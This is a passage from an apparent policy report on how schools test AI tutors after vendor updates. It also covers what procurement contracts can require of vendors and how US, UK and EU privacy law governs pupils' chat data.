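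Abbas and colleagues suggest a second measure, the share of requests that get a different kind of outcome from the new version. For a tutor, the kinds might be a hint, a full answer, a refusal and an alert to staff. If spoiled answers rose from 25 to 45 because the new version stopped giving the answer on 10 prompts and started giving it on 30, then 40 of the 500 outcomes changed, or 8%. Another update might stop giving the answer on all 25 old prompts and start giving it on 25 new ones. The rate of spoiled answers would stay at 5%, but 10% of the outcomes would have changed, and a school that looked only at the rate would miss it.

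This measure mainly shows teachers which replies to read. A change may be an improvement. Some outcomes will also differ by chance, so the school should run the old version twice to see how much its results vary. The measure also misses changes within a category, so it stays at zero if the hints become confusing but are still hints.

A district can seldom block a vendor's update, so it has to control its own use of the product. If a group of tests fails, the district can repeat them to rule out a false alarm. If they fail again, it can restrict the tutor to supervised lessons or switch it off until the vendor fixes the problem. The vendor can test an update before release and hold it back if it fails. Abbas and colleagues argue that the operator should not set its own limits alone, because it gains from loose ones. A district could reasonably ask its vendor to publish the limits and to meet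 them for each group of pupils as well as on average.

### Logs and complaints

Logs of pupils' conversations can show problems that the school did not think to test for. A staff member who reads 100 random conversations each month has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 3% of them. To find rarer faults, staff should also read every conversation that triggered an alert or a complaint. Random reading is still necessary, because a filter that has stopped working produces no alerts.

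*Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that districts report the number and type of complaints each year, how long they took to resolve and what changed as a result. The memo treats complaints as an early warning, and they will serve that purpose better if one person receives them all and records their dates, because five complaints from five schools in the week after an update look unremarkable separately. For marking software, the memo also recommends counting how often teachers override the machine's grade.

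The Federation recommends responding to serious harm by suspending the system if necessary, telling families and the state within about 48 to 72 hours, and working out the cause with the vendor. These rules would apply to high-risk systems, including those that affect grades. An ordinary tutor might not be covered, although a tutor that monitors pupils' mental health probably would be.

### England's product safety standards

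England has the most detailed official description of a safe AI tutor. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards under 13 headings. An update on 19 January 2026 added the sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The standards are for suppliers, and schools can use them when choosing products.

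The department expects suppliers to test new versions or models sufficiently before release to make sure they are safe, which includes model changes forced on vendors. It does not define "sufficiently" or ask suppliers to send schools the results. It also does not ask them to tell schools about a new model unless the product's intended uses change. Where a standard depends on the model provider, the department makes the supplier that deals with the school responsible, so a vendor cannot simply blame the company behind the model.

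Products for pupils should log every prompt and reply, and alert staff when a pupil seeks harmful content or discloses something that suggests a safeguarding problem. Before the product starts working, the school must enter and confirm contact details for its designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. Urgent alerts then go to that person within an agreed time. Confirming the details helps prevent alerts from going to someone who has left the school.

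Under the rules on teaching, a tutor should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. It should begin with hints or partial steps, ask the pupil to try, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Switching to a mode that gives answers more freely should take some effort or require a teacher's approval. The Turkish trial supports these rules, but only as a protection against harm to learning.

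The department also expects products to report how often pupils ask the system to do their thinking and how often it does so. Signs include clicking to reveal a solution, pasting text into an answer box, and accepting a suggestion that fills in most of the answer. Teachers should get these figures along with each pupil's time on the product. The figures could become the most useful routine check a school has. If the tutor gives answers twice as often after an update, while pupils ask for them as often as before, the report should show the change without anyone running a test. However, the vendor decides what its software counts, so a new detection rule could change the figures even if the tutor stays the same.

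Other standards would change how most chatbots sound. Products should avoid flattery, phrases such as "I think", and names that suggest a person, except in short role-play exercises. They should also have time limits that pupils cannot bypass. Davies (2026) suspected in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many tools already in schools fell short of the new sections. That seems likely, because language models readily talk about themselves in the first person.

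### Does anyone check compliance?

No official body checks whether products meet the standards, and suppliers assess themselves. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), which sells an AI platform for teachers, published a table of how it meets each standard. Two of its executives had helped the department develop the standards. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* offers schools questions to ask about any AI tool, with the company's answers for Skye, its spoken maths tutor. The questions are useful, and a supplier that answers them in public takes some risk, but the answers don't show how the product behaves with a determined 13-year-old.

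In evidence to Parliament, the EDDS Institute, which studies education technology, argued that relying on vendors' own reports leaves schools responsible for risks they cannot see. According to the Department for Education's training module *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), staff should always follow the standards, yet even diligent staff have no independent result to consult.

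The standards also need interpreting. The department is working with the University of Oxford on a collection of imagined products that comply, fail or fall in between. Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invited examples until mid-October 2026. A talking tutor called Skye would make a fair test case, because it is debatable whether the name suggests a person.

The government now plans to check products itself. In October 2026 it promised to consult on a certification scheme, after a pilot "evidence board" found that schools struggled to work out which products met their needs (Kenney, *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*, 2026). The consultation opened on 10 November. The Department for Education would run the scheme in-house, and taking part could become a legal requirement if too few companies volunteer (Lucas, *Ed tech certification scheme*, 2026). The proposals cover AI tutoring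 tools (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026).

Certification would improve on self-assessment, but its value for AI tutors depends on how it handles updates. If a vendor updates its tutor frequently, an annual certificate would often describe a version that pupils no longer use.

### Checklists in the United States

American districts mostly check paperwork. Sequeira reports that vendors typically sign a data agreement, fill in a security questionnaire and pass legal and privacy reviews. These checks are useful, but none of them would reveal that a tutor gives away answers.

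Some authorities ask for more. The Southern Regional Education Board published a checklist for buying and evaluating AI in 2025. Pennsylvania's education department tells schools to assess whether a tool improves pupils' performance and to keep a person involved if it is used for grading. New York City requires vendors to disclose what their AI tools can do. Chicago began blocking unapproved AI products on its network in December 2025, which helps it enforce its approval process. Carol Birks, the superintendent in Allentown, Pennsylvania, has a two-stage review but told Sequeira that the whole burden of vetting falls on individual districts and that state help would make a difference.

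The Federation of American Scientists proposes that states require a fuller review before districts buy high-risk systems. Districts would record error rates, known limitations and results for different groups of pupils. They would also record who tested the product and whether the testers had a financial interest in the sale. Approval would expire after three years unless the district could show that the system was accurate and had helped pupils. A vendor that updates often could change models about nine times in that period, so the annual reports would matter more than the expiry date.

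### Testing for many schools at once

It makes little sense for every district to write its own 500 prompts to test the same product. Sharing results would also help districts measure rare harm. Fifty districts that each ran 3,000 different tests would together have the 150,000 needed to lower the highest plausible rate to one harmful reply in 50,000 conversations. They could combine their results only if they had all tested the same model with the same instructions and filters, which they could not know without the vendor's help.

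British schools already rely on shared testing for web filters. The UK Safer Internet Centre runs an accreditation scheme that assesses filtering companies against set standards, so that each school does not have to. According to Powell's *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone*, the Centre warns that accreditation is no guarantee and does not cover monitoring, and that schools still need to test what they use.

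Independent reviewers such as Common Sense Media can help a school draw up a shortlist, though their ratings describe a product only as it was when they tried it. A state education department could go further by keeping a voluntary register of vendors that have passed a state review, as the Federation proposes, and withdrawing approval when necessary. Districts could still buy from other vendors if they did the full review themselves. The Federation also suggests that public universities carry out validation studies, and that states help small vendors through the process so that the register does not favour big companies. Regional bodies like those that negotiate contracts for New York's districts could do the same work on a smaller scale.

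Testers need access to each new version before pupils get it. They could publish the results for each kind of failure but keep their prompts secret, so that vendors could not tune their products to them. Each school would still have to check its own settings, starting with whether a safeguarding alert reaches someone who is at work that day.

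## What can a contract require of the vendor?

A contract can require a vendor to warn a school before the AI model changes, keep records, allow testing and pay when the product fails. Each clause puts a burden on the vendor, and a vendor whose product runs on another company's model cannot be sure of meeting them all. The template contracts available to schools set much firmer terms for pupils' data than for changes to the model.

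The newest of these texts is the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). The Academy is a training body that the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union, set up with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies founded by the City of San José in 2023, offers a template Vendor Agreement to attach to AI contracts. US federal agencies follow memo M-25-22 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document with clauses that public buyers may add to a contract for a high-risk system, such as marking software that steers a pupil's education.

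### Notice before the model changes

A notice clause gives the school time to run its test conversations on the old version before it is replaced, and to tell teachers about the change. One vendor's template, Aona AI's *AI Vendor Contract Clauses*, suggests 60 days' written notice of any material change to the model or its hidden instructions that affects accuracy, safety filters or data handling.

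Having to give schools notice leaves the vendor less time to choose and test a replacement model. OpenAI gave developers three months' warning that it would shut down GPT-4o, so a vendor that owed its schools 60 days' notice had about a month to do both. Anthropic's minimum notice is also 60 days, so a vendor that waited for Anthropic's email would have to write to schools the same day, before testing anything. The vendor could avoid this by replacing old models well before they are retired.

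Requiring sixty days' notice of every change would also be bad for schools, because it would delay repairs and improvements. A sensible clause would require advance notice of a new model, a new model provider or a new default setting. A dated public log is enough for smaller changes, and the vendor can make urgent safety repairs immediately if it tells schools the same day.

Clauses that require the vendor to give notice of "material" changes often fail because the vendor decides what counts as material. A list of specific changes is harder to dispute. These clauses also fail when nobody reads the notice, as seems to have happened in some districts before Gemini appeared in Google Classroom, so the contract should name the person who receives it.

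The union standard comes closest to a real notice requirement. A vendor may not activate "material changes to how the AI operates" without giving notice and letting administrators manage the settings. But the timing depends on each district's own licence, and a vendor may give notice by posting it on a website. A 30-day figure appears only in a checklist for the Academy's own use. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* tells districts that they "control material new features", which suggests more control than the full text gives them. Administrators can turn a feature on or off, but they have no right to keep it running on the old model, so a district that dislikes the new model may have to switch off the tutor.

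Under the federal memo M-25-22, federal agencies "should consider" requiring vendors to give notice before adding new AI features or components, so each agency decides whether to require it. The memo does not cover school districts, but they can borrow from it.

The EU clauses do not require the supplier to give advance notice of changes. The supplier must update its documents with every "Substantial Modification" and then share them, so pupils could learn of a change before their school does. The definition of that term excludes changes that the supplier foresaw in its original assessment. A supplier that listed regular model upgrades as planned changes could probably replace the model several times without triggering the clause, although it would have to describe those changes in its technical documentation.

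The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes ten provisions in its Vendor Agreement, including ones on performance, bias, human oversight and auditing. Vendors must also complete an AI FactSheet, which summarizes the system's technical details, and keep it up to date. The guide doesn't mention a requirement that vendors give notice before changing the system, so a district that uses the template should check the agreement's wording and add a deadline for notice if it lacks one. Even an updated FactSheet depends on the vendor describing its own product accurately. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is little evidence about how agencies use such documents.

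### Pinning, refusing and reversing

A pinning clause requires the vendor to keep the school on one model version for a set period. Aona AI's template allows up to 12 months from the version's release, so the period may end during the school year. A vendor that chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the school year starting in August 2026 could have kept it under that clause only until September, because Anthropic had released the model the previous September. A period that starts on the first day of term would serve a school better.

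Pinning the model version means the vendor has to run and repair several versions at once, and it will probably charge more to cover the cost. The clause also has to cover the system's hidden instructions and filters, because otherwise the vendor can keep the model fixed and still change what pupils see.

A right to refuse updates goes further, because the school can delay a change until it has tested it. Few vendors of a shared online product could offer this to every customer, since each refusal would leave one more old version to maintain. M-25-22 encourages, but does not require, a more modest term under which the vendor must meet agreed performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the previous version if the new one falls short.

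For a tutor, the standards could be the limits in the school's own regression test, such as no more than 35 spoiled answers in 500. The vendor would then know in advance what it had to achieve, and neither side would need to argue about whether a reply was good. But the vendor cannot keep a promise to restore the old version once the model provider has retired it, which is when schools most often face an unwanted change. The contract therefore needs a fallback, such as letting the school leave or switch the tutor off without paying for the lost weeks.

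### Records and the right to test

Without logs, a school cannot later show what the tutor told a pupil. The EU clauses require the supplier to keep the system's automatic logs for the whole agreement, as far as it controls them, and hand them over at the end, but they make real-time access optional. Schools should also insist that each entry records the model and the version of the instructions, or they won't be able to tell from the logs which change caused a problem.

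Keeping conversations for years is expensive and creates a privacy risk. Under the union standard, each district sets how long the vendor keeps pupils' prompts and the replies. The Academy intends to delete its conversations at the end of each session unless it has chosen a longer period. A district that copied this setting would protect its pupils from a data leak but lose the evidence for almost any complaint. The standard does require 180 days of access logs, but these only record who opened the data. A better compromise might be to keep conversations until the deadline for appeals and complaints has passed.

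The strongest part of M-25-22 is the right to test. Contracts must let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the system using its own data, with enough access and time to do so. The vendor should not be able to see the test data, but this is hard to ensure with an AI tutor because every test question passes through the vendor's servers. In practice, the agency can instead test with new questions from accounts that look ordinary.

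Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused more than 34,000 people between 2013 and 2015. The Federation of American Scientists found that neither the state's original $52 million contract nor its $78 million contract for a replacement system had meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits.

Testing takes little of the vendor's computing time, but publishing the results can reduce its sales. M-25-22 protects disclosure only within the agency. The EU clauses go further by letting the buyer audit the supplier once a year and after any Substantial Modification, and publish the conclusions. The buyer pays for the audit, including the supplier's reasonable costs, but the supplier gets no fee if the audit finds that it broke its obligations. Schools would also benefit from permission to share results with other districts, because a single district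 cannot run enough tests to measure rare harm.

California puts more of the work on the vendor. The California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) require the contractor to measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of the system's output over time, and to share both the measurements and the output when the state requests them. This suits a district without staff to run tests. But because the vendor is evaluating its own system, the right to see the raw output matters more than the measurements.

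### Credits, indemnity and termination

A service credit reduces the next bill when the product misses an agreed standard. Vendors readily accept credits when the standard is availability, the share of time the product is online. However, a tutor that is online all week but teaches a wrong method still meets that standard. Credits are also small. On Garden Grove's $117,490 bill for a year of Khanmigo and the district platform, a 10% credit for one bad month would be worth about $980. A district that gets its product free, as Broward County did, has no bill to reduce. Credits are more useful if they depend on the regression test, and if the district can end the contract after two failures in a year.

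An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from specified claims, so its value depends on which claims it covers. Under the EU clauses, suppliers cover claims over intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights. A family's claim over a wrong mark would probably not be covered. Everett, a city in Washington state, got broader protection from the AI company Govstream. The city's *AI Supplemental Terms* require Govstream to indemnify it against third-party claims, and make any failure to follow the AI terms a material breach. Small vendors have reason to fear wide indemnities, because one serious claim could exceed everything they own. An indemnity from such a vendor may also be worth very little to the school, because the vendor could not pay a large claim.

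Most contracts let a buyer leave if the vendor commits a serious breach and does not fix it. But a model change can make an AI tutor worse without breaching any term. A termination for convenience clause lets the buyer leave without proving a breach. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a nonprofit that advises governments on buying, recommends a 60- to 90-day termination clause. Vendors may charge more for such a clause because it makes their income less predictable. It also does little for a school that has paid for the year in advance, unless the vendor must refund the unused months.

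The union standard gives districts an unusual exit right. A vendor must offer advance notice of any new subprocessor, meaning another company that will handle pupils' data. If a district objects on privacy, security or compliance grounds and does not get a satisfactory answer, it can cancel the affected product without penalty. In effect, this covers a vendor that moves its tutor from OpenAI to Google, but not one that switches between OpenAI models, which could change the tutor just as much.

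| Text | Notice before a model changes | Checks by the buyer | Indemnity from the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFT standard | Required for "material changes", with no fixed period | Mostly certificates and reports that the vendor supplies | Covers the Academy and the union, but not districts |
| GovAI Vendor Agreement | The guide mentions only an updated FactSheet | Includes a provision on auditing | The guide mentions none |
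| M-25-22 | Agencies "should consider" it | Agencies must be able to test with their own data | Not among the required terms |
| EU clauses | Not required, and updated documents follow the change | Yearly audit, with conclusions the buyer may publish | Intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights |

The EU clauses also need to be part of a fuller contract, because they contain no conditions on payment, acceptance or liability (Sanchez-Graells, *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*).

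### The union standard in use

Microsoft signed the standard on 7 September 2026. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reported that the terms could apply to existing contracts from 1 November. According to K-12 Dive, a district can add them without renewing or renegotiating its contract. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reported that Anthropic signed an agreement aligned with the standard on 10 November, and that the agreement's terms apply to the company's existing agreements with districts. OpenAI was still negotiating in September.

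Take-up has been slow. About two dozen of the more than 10,000 US school districts had expressed interest by early December, which does not commit them to signing, according to figures from Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools. He told Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, that the terms are a chance to "raise the bar". However, the terms had been available for only a month, and many districts review their contracts in spring.

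Once a district's own contract includes terms such as the ban on training models with pupils' data and the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, the district can enforce them through ordinary contract remedies. It can end the contract if the vendor fails to fix a material breach, claim damages, or ask a court to stop continuing harm.

The Academy's remedies are weaker. It can remove a company from the standard and announce that publicly, but only after senior staff from both sides have talked and the company has had a reasonable time to fix the problem. It cannot remove a company that is still working diligently on a repair. The Academy also has a five-year, $23 million partnership with the companies it would have to punish. Enforcement is still possible, but a district should rely on its own contract.

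The standard applies to products designed mainly for education, so it may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that a school licenses. Microsoft can withdraw on 60 days' notice, and the agreement lapses after two years unless both sides renew it. Microsoft signed without an AI management certificate that the standard lists as required. It aims to have one by the end of 2027, which the text allows.

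Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for the city's moratorium, told Keierleber that the standard is "a giant nothingburger" because it fails to address AI's effects on learning and well-being. She is largely right about learning, because no clause requires evidence that a product helps pupils learn, or that it still does after an update. Vendors must fund an independent study of how their products perform for different groups of pupils, but districts cannot enforce that promise.

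Clancy criticizes the standard too harshly on well-being. It bans features designed to foster emotional attachment or to keep pupils engaged longer than the task requires. It also requires vendors to evaluate their safeguards on subjects such as self-harm. Her deeper objection is probably to having AI in classrooms at all, which a purchasing contract cannot settle.

### Paying for results

A district could make part of the price depend on how much students learn. The Open Contracting Partnership advises public bodies to buy outcomes instead of features. For an AI tutor, that might mean paying for growth in maths scores instead of a chat window with hints. M-25-22 strongly encourages performance-based contracts, but tells agencies to consider carefully whether the measures they pay for are correctly tied to the outcomes they want.

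The warning matters a great deal in schools because pupils' scores grow even without the product. Suppose a district buys a maths tutor for 1,000 pupils. It pays $15 per pupil at the start of the year and another $25 for each pupil whose score grows by at least the typical amount, up to a maximum of $40,000 in total.

If "typical" means the median, about half the pupils will reach the target without a tutor. The vendor of a tutor that has no effect would therefore earn $12,500 in results payments, or $27,500 in total. Suppose instead that the tutor raises scores by 0.06 standard deviations, as Khan Academy with Khanmigo did in Tennessee. If pupils' growth varies about half as much as their scores, the share reaching the target would rise from 50% to about 55%. The vendor would then earn $28,750, only $1,250 more than for a tutor that has no effect.

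Paying for the gain over a comparison group would remove this problem, but chance would then affect whether the vendor is paid. If a lottery gave the tutor to 500 pupils and another 500 went without, the uncertainty in the difference between their average growth would be about 0.03 standard deviations, half the size of the gain. If the district paid for any measured gain above 0.03, the vendor of a useful tutor would miss the payment about one time in six, and the vendor of a useless one would receive it just as often. Results payments make more sense across a state, where more pupils would be involved, or for products whose expected effect is much bigger.

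A vendor that accepts payment by results will also want a minimum-use clause, which excuses poor results when pupils do not use the product enough. This is fair in principle, since a tutor cannot help a pupil who never opens it. But use is usually so low that the clause can determine the whole bill. If the minimum is 30 minutes a week and 5% of pupils reach it, as the usual rule of thumb suggests, a clause applied to each pupil would excuse the vendor for the other 95%.

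A difference of a few words in the clause changes the district's bill by nearly $24,000. If the vendor automatically earns the $25 for every pupil below the minimum, the district pays for 950 pupils who hardly used the tutor, and the total comes to about $39,400, almost the maximum. If those pupils are left out of the calculation, the vendor gets its $15,000 fixed fee plus roughly $700.

The second version also needs care, because the 50 pupils who remain may be the keenest, who would have improved anyway, and the vendor's own software usually counts the minutes. A better test is whether the school provided the agreed sessions. If the school cancelled them, the vendor should not be penalised. But many pupils in the Stanford reading trials never logged on even in scheduled time, and a vendor that makes an unappealing product should share the risk that pupils won't use it.

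### Who can insist on these terms?

The Federation of American Scientists warns that thousands of districts negotiate separately with sophisticated vendors, that contracts can limit audit rights, and that smaller districts are most exposed to vendor assurances they cannot check. The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026) gives lawyers good model clauses, with fallback positions for negotiation. It is 59 pages long and assumes that the buyer has an in-house lawyer, which a small district may not have.

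A district will often get the vendor's standard terms. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* recommends comparing those terms with the buyer's needs to find gaps, which a district could realistically do in an afternoon. The guide also cautions that unrealistic demands can prolong a negotiation or make it fail. The district can then decide which gaps to accept, and it can also buy for a shorter term.

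Large districts are not guaranteed to get the terms they want either. Google told districts that opted out of its AI features that they would lose access to its search engine, and Los Angeles, the country's second-largest district, was among those in dispute with the company. The week of Keierleber's article, 39 Democrats in Washington sent a letter urging federal regulators to investigate.

Districts can gain bargaining power by buying together. The GovAI Coalition (2025) had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025, and members had submitted over 100 cooperative purchasing contracts. Its online contract hub helps agencies find agreements to "piggyback" on, meaning they buy on terms another public body has already negotiated. This saves legal work, but the later buyer also inherits the first buyer's mistakes and sometimes an old price, which is costly when prices fall as fast as Khanmigo's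 did.

A state could do more. The Federation proposes model clauses that a state would require or strongly encourage districts to use, including rights to an independent audit and to end the contract over material failures. Vendors would then face one set of terms instead of hundreds. The AFT achieved something similar without a state. After what it calls months of intense negotiations, it secured terms from Microsoft that any district can now request and that few could have won alone. The strongest terms cover pupils' data, because that was the union's priority. Districts that cared most about model changes could bargain together for a notice period.

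A vendor doesn't control its model provider, however hard the district bargains. OpenAI or Anthropic can retire a model after one year, so an honest vendor will refuse to promise the same model for three, though a desperate one may sign. Districts do better to ask for something the vendor can deliver, such as passing on the provider's retirement notices within a few days, testing the replacement model against the school's limits, and refunding the unused months if the replacement fails.

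The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has proposed a clause that would make a contractor responsible for its AI provider's compliance, according to JD Supra. The text of the clause, GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, places data-protection duties on both companies. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal vendors, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

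In schools, this approach would give a district one company to hold responsible and push vendors to bargain harder with their AI providers. But a small education company has little more influence over OpenAI than a district has, so some small vendors would leave the market and others would accept liabilities they could never pay.

Signing agreements with the providers themselves is more promising, and those with Microsoft and Anthropic are a start, but they cover only districts that buy from those companies. If a pupil uses a Claude model through Khanmigo, the school's contract is with Khan Academy, so Anthropic's agreement changes nothing for that school unless Khan Academy passes on the same terms.

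## Who controls pupils' data?

By law, the school or district usually controls its pupils' data, but the vendor and its subcontractors hold it, and districts seldom check what those companies do with it. Privacy law also focuses more on which companies hold a pupil's data than on what their software does, so a vendor may have to account for a new model provider but rarely for a new model.

### What a tutor collects and who receives it

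An AI tutor collects much more about a pupil than a gradebook does. Besides the name, date of birth and class list that the district supplies, the vendor stores what the pupil typed, which questions she got wrong and how long she worked. In England, the Department for Education also expects tutors to report how personal and emotional each pupil's exchanges are, without showing teachers the content. To do this, the software has to analyse private remarks, such as a pupil's explanation that her essay is late because her mother is in hospital.

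When a pupil types something into Khanmigo, it reaches Khan Academy and at least one of its model providers. With some products, the school may not know everyone who receives the data. Naviance, a college-planning platform that many US districts use, contained analytics code from other companies. In 2023 a Chicago pupil sued, alleging that the analytics company Heap and others had intercepted pupils' confidential communications without consent, K-12 Dive reported. The defendants, who included Chicago's Board of Education, denied wrongdoing.

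### FERPA and the "school official"

The main US federal law on pupils' data, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, generally requires a school to get a parent's consent before it discloses personal information from a pupil's education records. In written testimony to a House of Representatives committee, Venzke counted 16 exceptions. Schools that buy AI tutors rely on the exception for "school officials", which can include outside contractors. The contractor must do a job that school staff would otherwise do and use the records only for that job, and the school must directly control how the contractor uses and keeps the records.

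Khan Academy changes its list of model providers by editing a web page, so FERPA's term "direct control" overstates the school's control over the arrangement. FERPA lets a contractor pass records to another company on the school's behalf if that company meets the same conditions, but the contractor does not have to warn the school first. If the provider only swaps one model for another, FERPA requires nothing new.

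A different exception covers emergencies. If a pupil tells the tutor that she plans to hurt herself, the school may tell people who can protect her. The threat must be "articulable and significant", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) and Its Exceptions*.

The Education Department enforces FERPA mainly against schools. It can withhold federal funds from a school that does not fix a violation, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and it can make schools deny access to their records for at least five years to a company that misused them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that families cannot sue under FERPA. In its 2026 agenda, the department planned to propose changes in September to the rules on vendors and to the definition of an education record, according to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026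 higher ed rule agenda* (2026). The definition would help settle whether an AI tutor's chat log on a vendor's server is a record that parents may inspect.

### Children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) gives parents control over the data that online services collect from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, enforces it against companies. The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply, K-12 Dive reported. A company now needs separate parental consent before it gives a child's data to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC does not regard disclosing data to train AI as integral. Companies must also have a written retention policy and may not keep children's data indefinitely.

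A model provider that only generates the tutor's replies probably counts as integral to the service, so the vendor could add one without asking parents again. The vendor still needs the provider's written assurance that it will protect the data.

The amended rule does not settle whether a school can consent on parents' behalf. The FTC's long-standing guidance allows this, and the agency had proposed to write it into the rule. It dropped the proposal because the Education Department was about to revise FERPA, according to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025) notes that the FTC will keep applying the guidance. The Public Interest Privacy Center (PIPC) was "incredibly disappointed" that the proposal was dropped. PIPC's *Webinar on New COPPA Rule and PIPC's Initial Thoughts* recounts a warning from the school superintendents'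 association that teachers might stop using such tools altogether without school consent. That risk is real, but a parent who never agreed to an AI tutor may reasonably feel that guidance is a weak basis for the school to agree instead.

### State laws

Many states have their own student-privacy laws that apply directly to vendors. California's law, known as KOPIPA, bars vendors from selling pupils' information or using it for targeted advertising, but lets them use it to improve their own products. Illinois requires vendors to give schools a list of the companies that receive pupils' data and to update it twice a year.

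For years, states rarely enforced these laws. California's took effect in 2016, but the first enforcement action under it came in November 2025, when California, Connecticut and New York reached a $5.1 million settlement with Illuminate Education, a company that stored pupils' records, over a data breach (Wilson Sonsini, *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General*, 2025).

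### Controllers and processors

In the UK and the EU, data protection law divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. For an AI tutor, the school is normally the controller, the vendor its processor and the model provider a sub-processor. The vendor needs the school's written authorisation to add a sub-processor. If the school has given general authorisation in advance, the vendor must still tell the school about each new sub-processor in time for the school to object. The vendor remains liable to the school for the sub-processor's failures.

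A vendor that uses pupils' conversations for its own purposes, such as training its model, becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal justification, which need not be consent. The Department for Education points vendors to the UK regulator's view that the likely basis for AI products used by children is "legitimate interest", which means weighing the company's reasons against the child's rights. The department's intellectual property rule is stricter. Suppliers may not use pupils' original work for training or product improvement without permission, which must come from a parent if the pupil is under 18. A pupil's essay about *Macbeth* may therefore get more protection than a remark that their mother is in hospital, because the remark is probably too short for copyright.

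| Law | Who enforces it | If the vendor adds a model provider | If the same provider changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERPA (US) | Education Department, mainly against schools | The new company must meet the same conditions, but the school gets no advance notice | Nothing required |
| COPPA (US, under 13) | FTC and state attorneys general | Written assurances, plus parental consent if the company will train AI on the data | Nothing required unless the use of data changes |
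| Illinois student-privacy law | State attorney general | New company appears on the next twice-yearly list | Nothing required |
| UK and EU data protection law | National regulators | Written authorisation, with a chance to object | The school may need to review its impact assessment |

An impact assessment is a written analysis of the risks to people whose data an organisation uses. The Department for Education expects suppliers to keep one up to date throughout a product's life, so a change of AI model is more likely to be recorded there than in other data protection paperwork. If the new model is more likely to generate questions about pupils' feelings, the assessment should be updated, even though the same companies hold the data.

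### Shared agreements and the ownership of chat logs

Sequeira reports that the California Student Privacy Alliance wrote one agreement that a vendor signs for many school systems at once, and keeps a searchable database of the vendors that have signed. This saves each district from negotiating its own agreement, but a district still has to find out whether a vendor complies, because the database only records who has signed.

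Allentown, the Pennsylvania district with the two-stage review, requires that all chat logs and other user-generated data remain its exclusive property. The vendor must also promise not to sell pupils' data or train AI models on them. Ownership helps most at the end of a contract, when the district can demand a copy of the logs and require the vendor to delete its own. It is much less useful against theft. PowerSchool, from which hackers stole pupils' data, told K-12 Dive that its customers own their data.

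### Why deletion is hard after training

Training a model on a conversation makes tiny changes to many of its weights, and these mix with the changes made by the rest of the training text. If the vendor later deletes the conversation from its files, the weights stay the same. Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, usually ones that appeared many times. The chance that an AI tutor would repeat one pupil's remark to a stranger is therefore small, but the vendor cannot show that it is zero.

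The only certain way to remove pupils' data from a trained model is to return to a copy from before the data went in and train it again without them. This is practical for a vendor that has fine-tuned an existing model (trained it a little further on its own examples), because the vendor can throw the fine-tuned copy away. In 2022 the FTC made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built on data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without parental consent. A regulator would find it much harder to impose that order on a model with hundreds of millions of users. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods that reduce the data's influence without retraining from the earlier copy, but it is hard to verify that they have worked.

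Allentown, New York City and the union standard all prohibit vendors from training AI models on pupils' data. These bans address the use that is hardest to undo, but they still allow uses that don't change a model's weights. Vendor staff can read conversations and rewrite the tutor's instructions in response. The vendor can also compare two models by testing them on pupils, or add a pupil's earlier conversations to her next question, as Khan Academy has tested. The companies can still store the conversations, and hackers can steal them.

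A contract that bans the vendor from training "foundation models" on pupils' data could still leave it free to fine-tune its own tutor, so the contract should name fine-tuning too. A ban that covers only "personal information" may let the vendor train on conversations once it has removed the names. Removing names does little to protect a pupil who writes about her father's trial, because people in her town could still recognise her.

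A district would probably regret banning every kind of product improvement, because a vendor that is not allowed to examine conversations cannot tell whether an update has made its tutor worse. It would be better to ban training and fine-tuning, allow the vendor to test on its own systems, and set a date for deleting the conversations.

### The PowerSchool breach

PowerSchool runs the most widely used student information system in American schools, a database of enrolment, contact and other records. In December 2024 hackers stole a large part of the data. The system is not an AI tutor, but the breach is a clear example of a vendor losing pupils' data despite promising to protect it.

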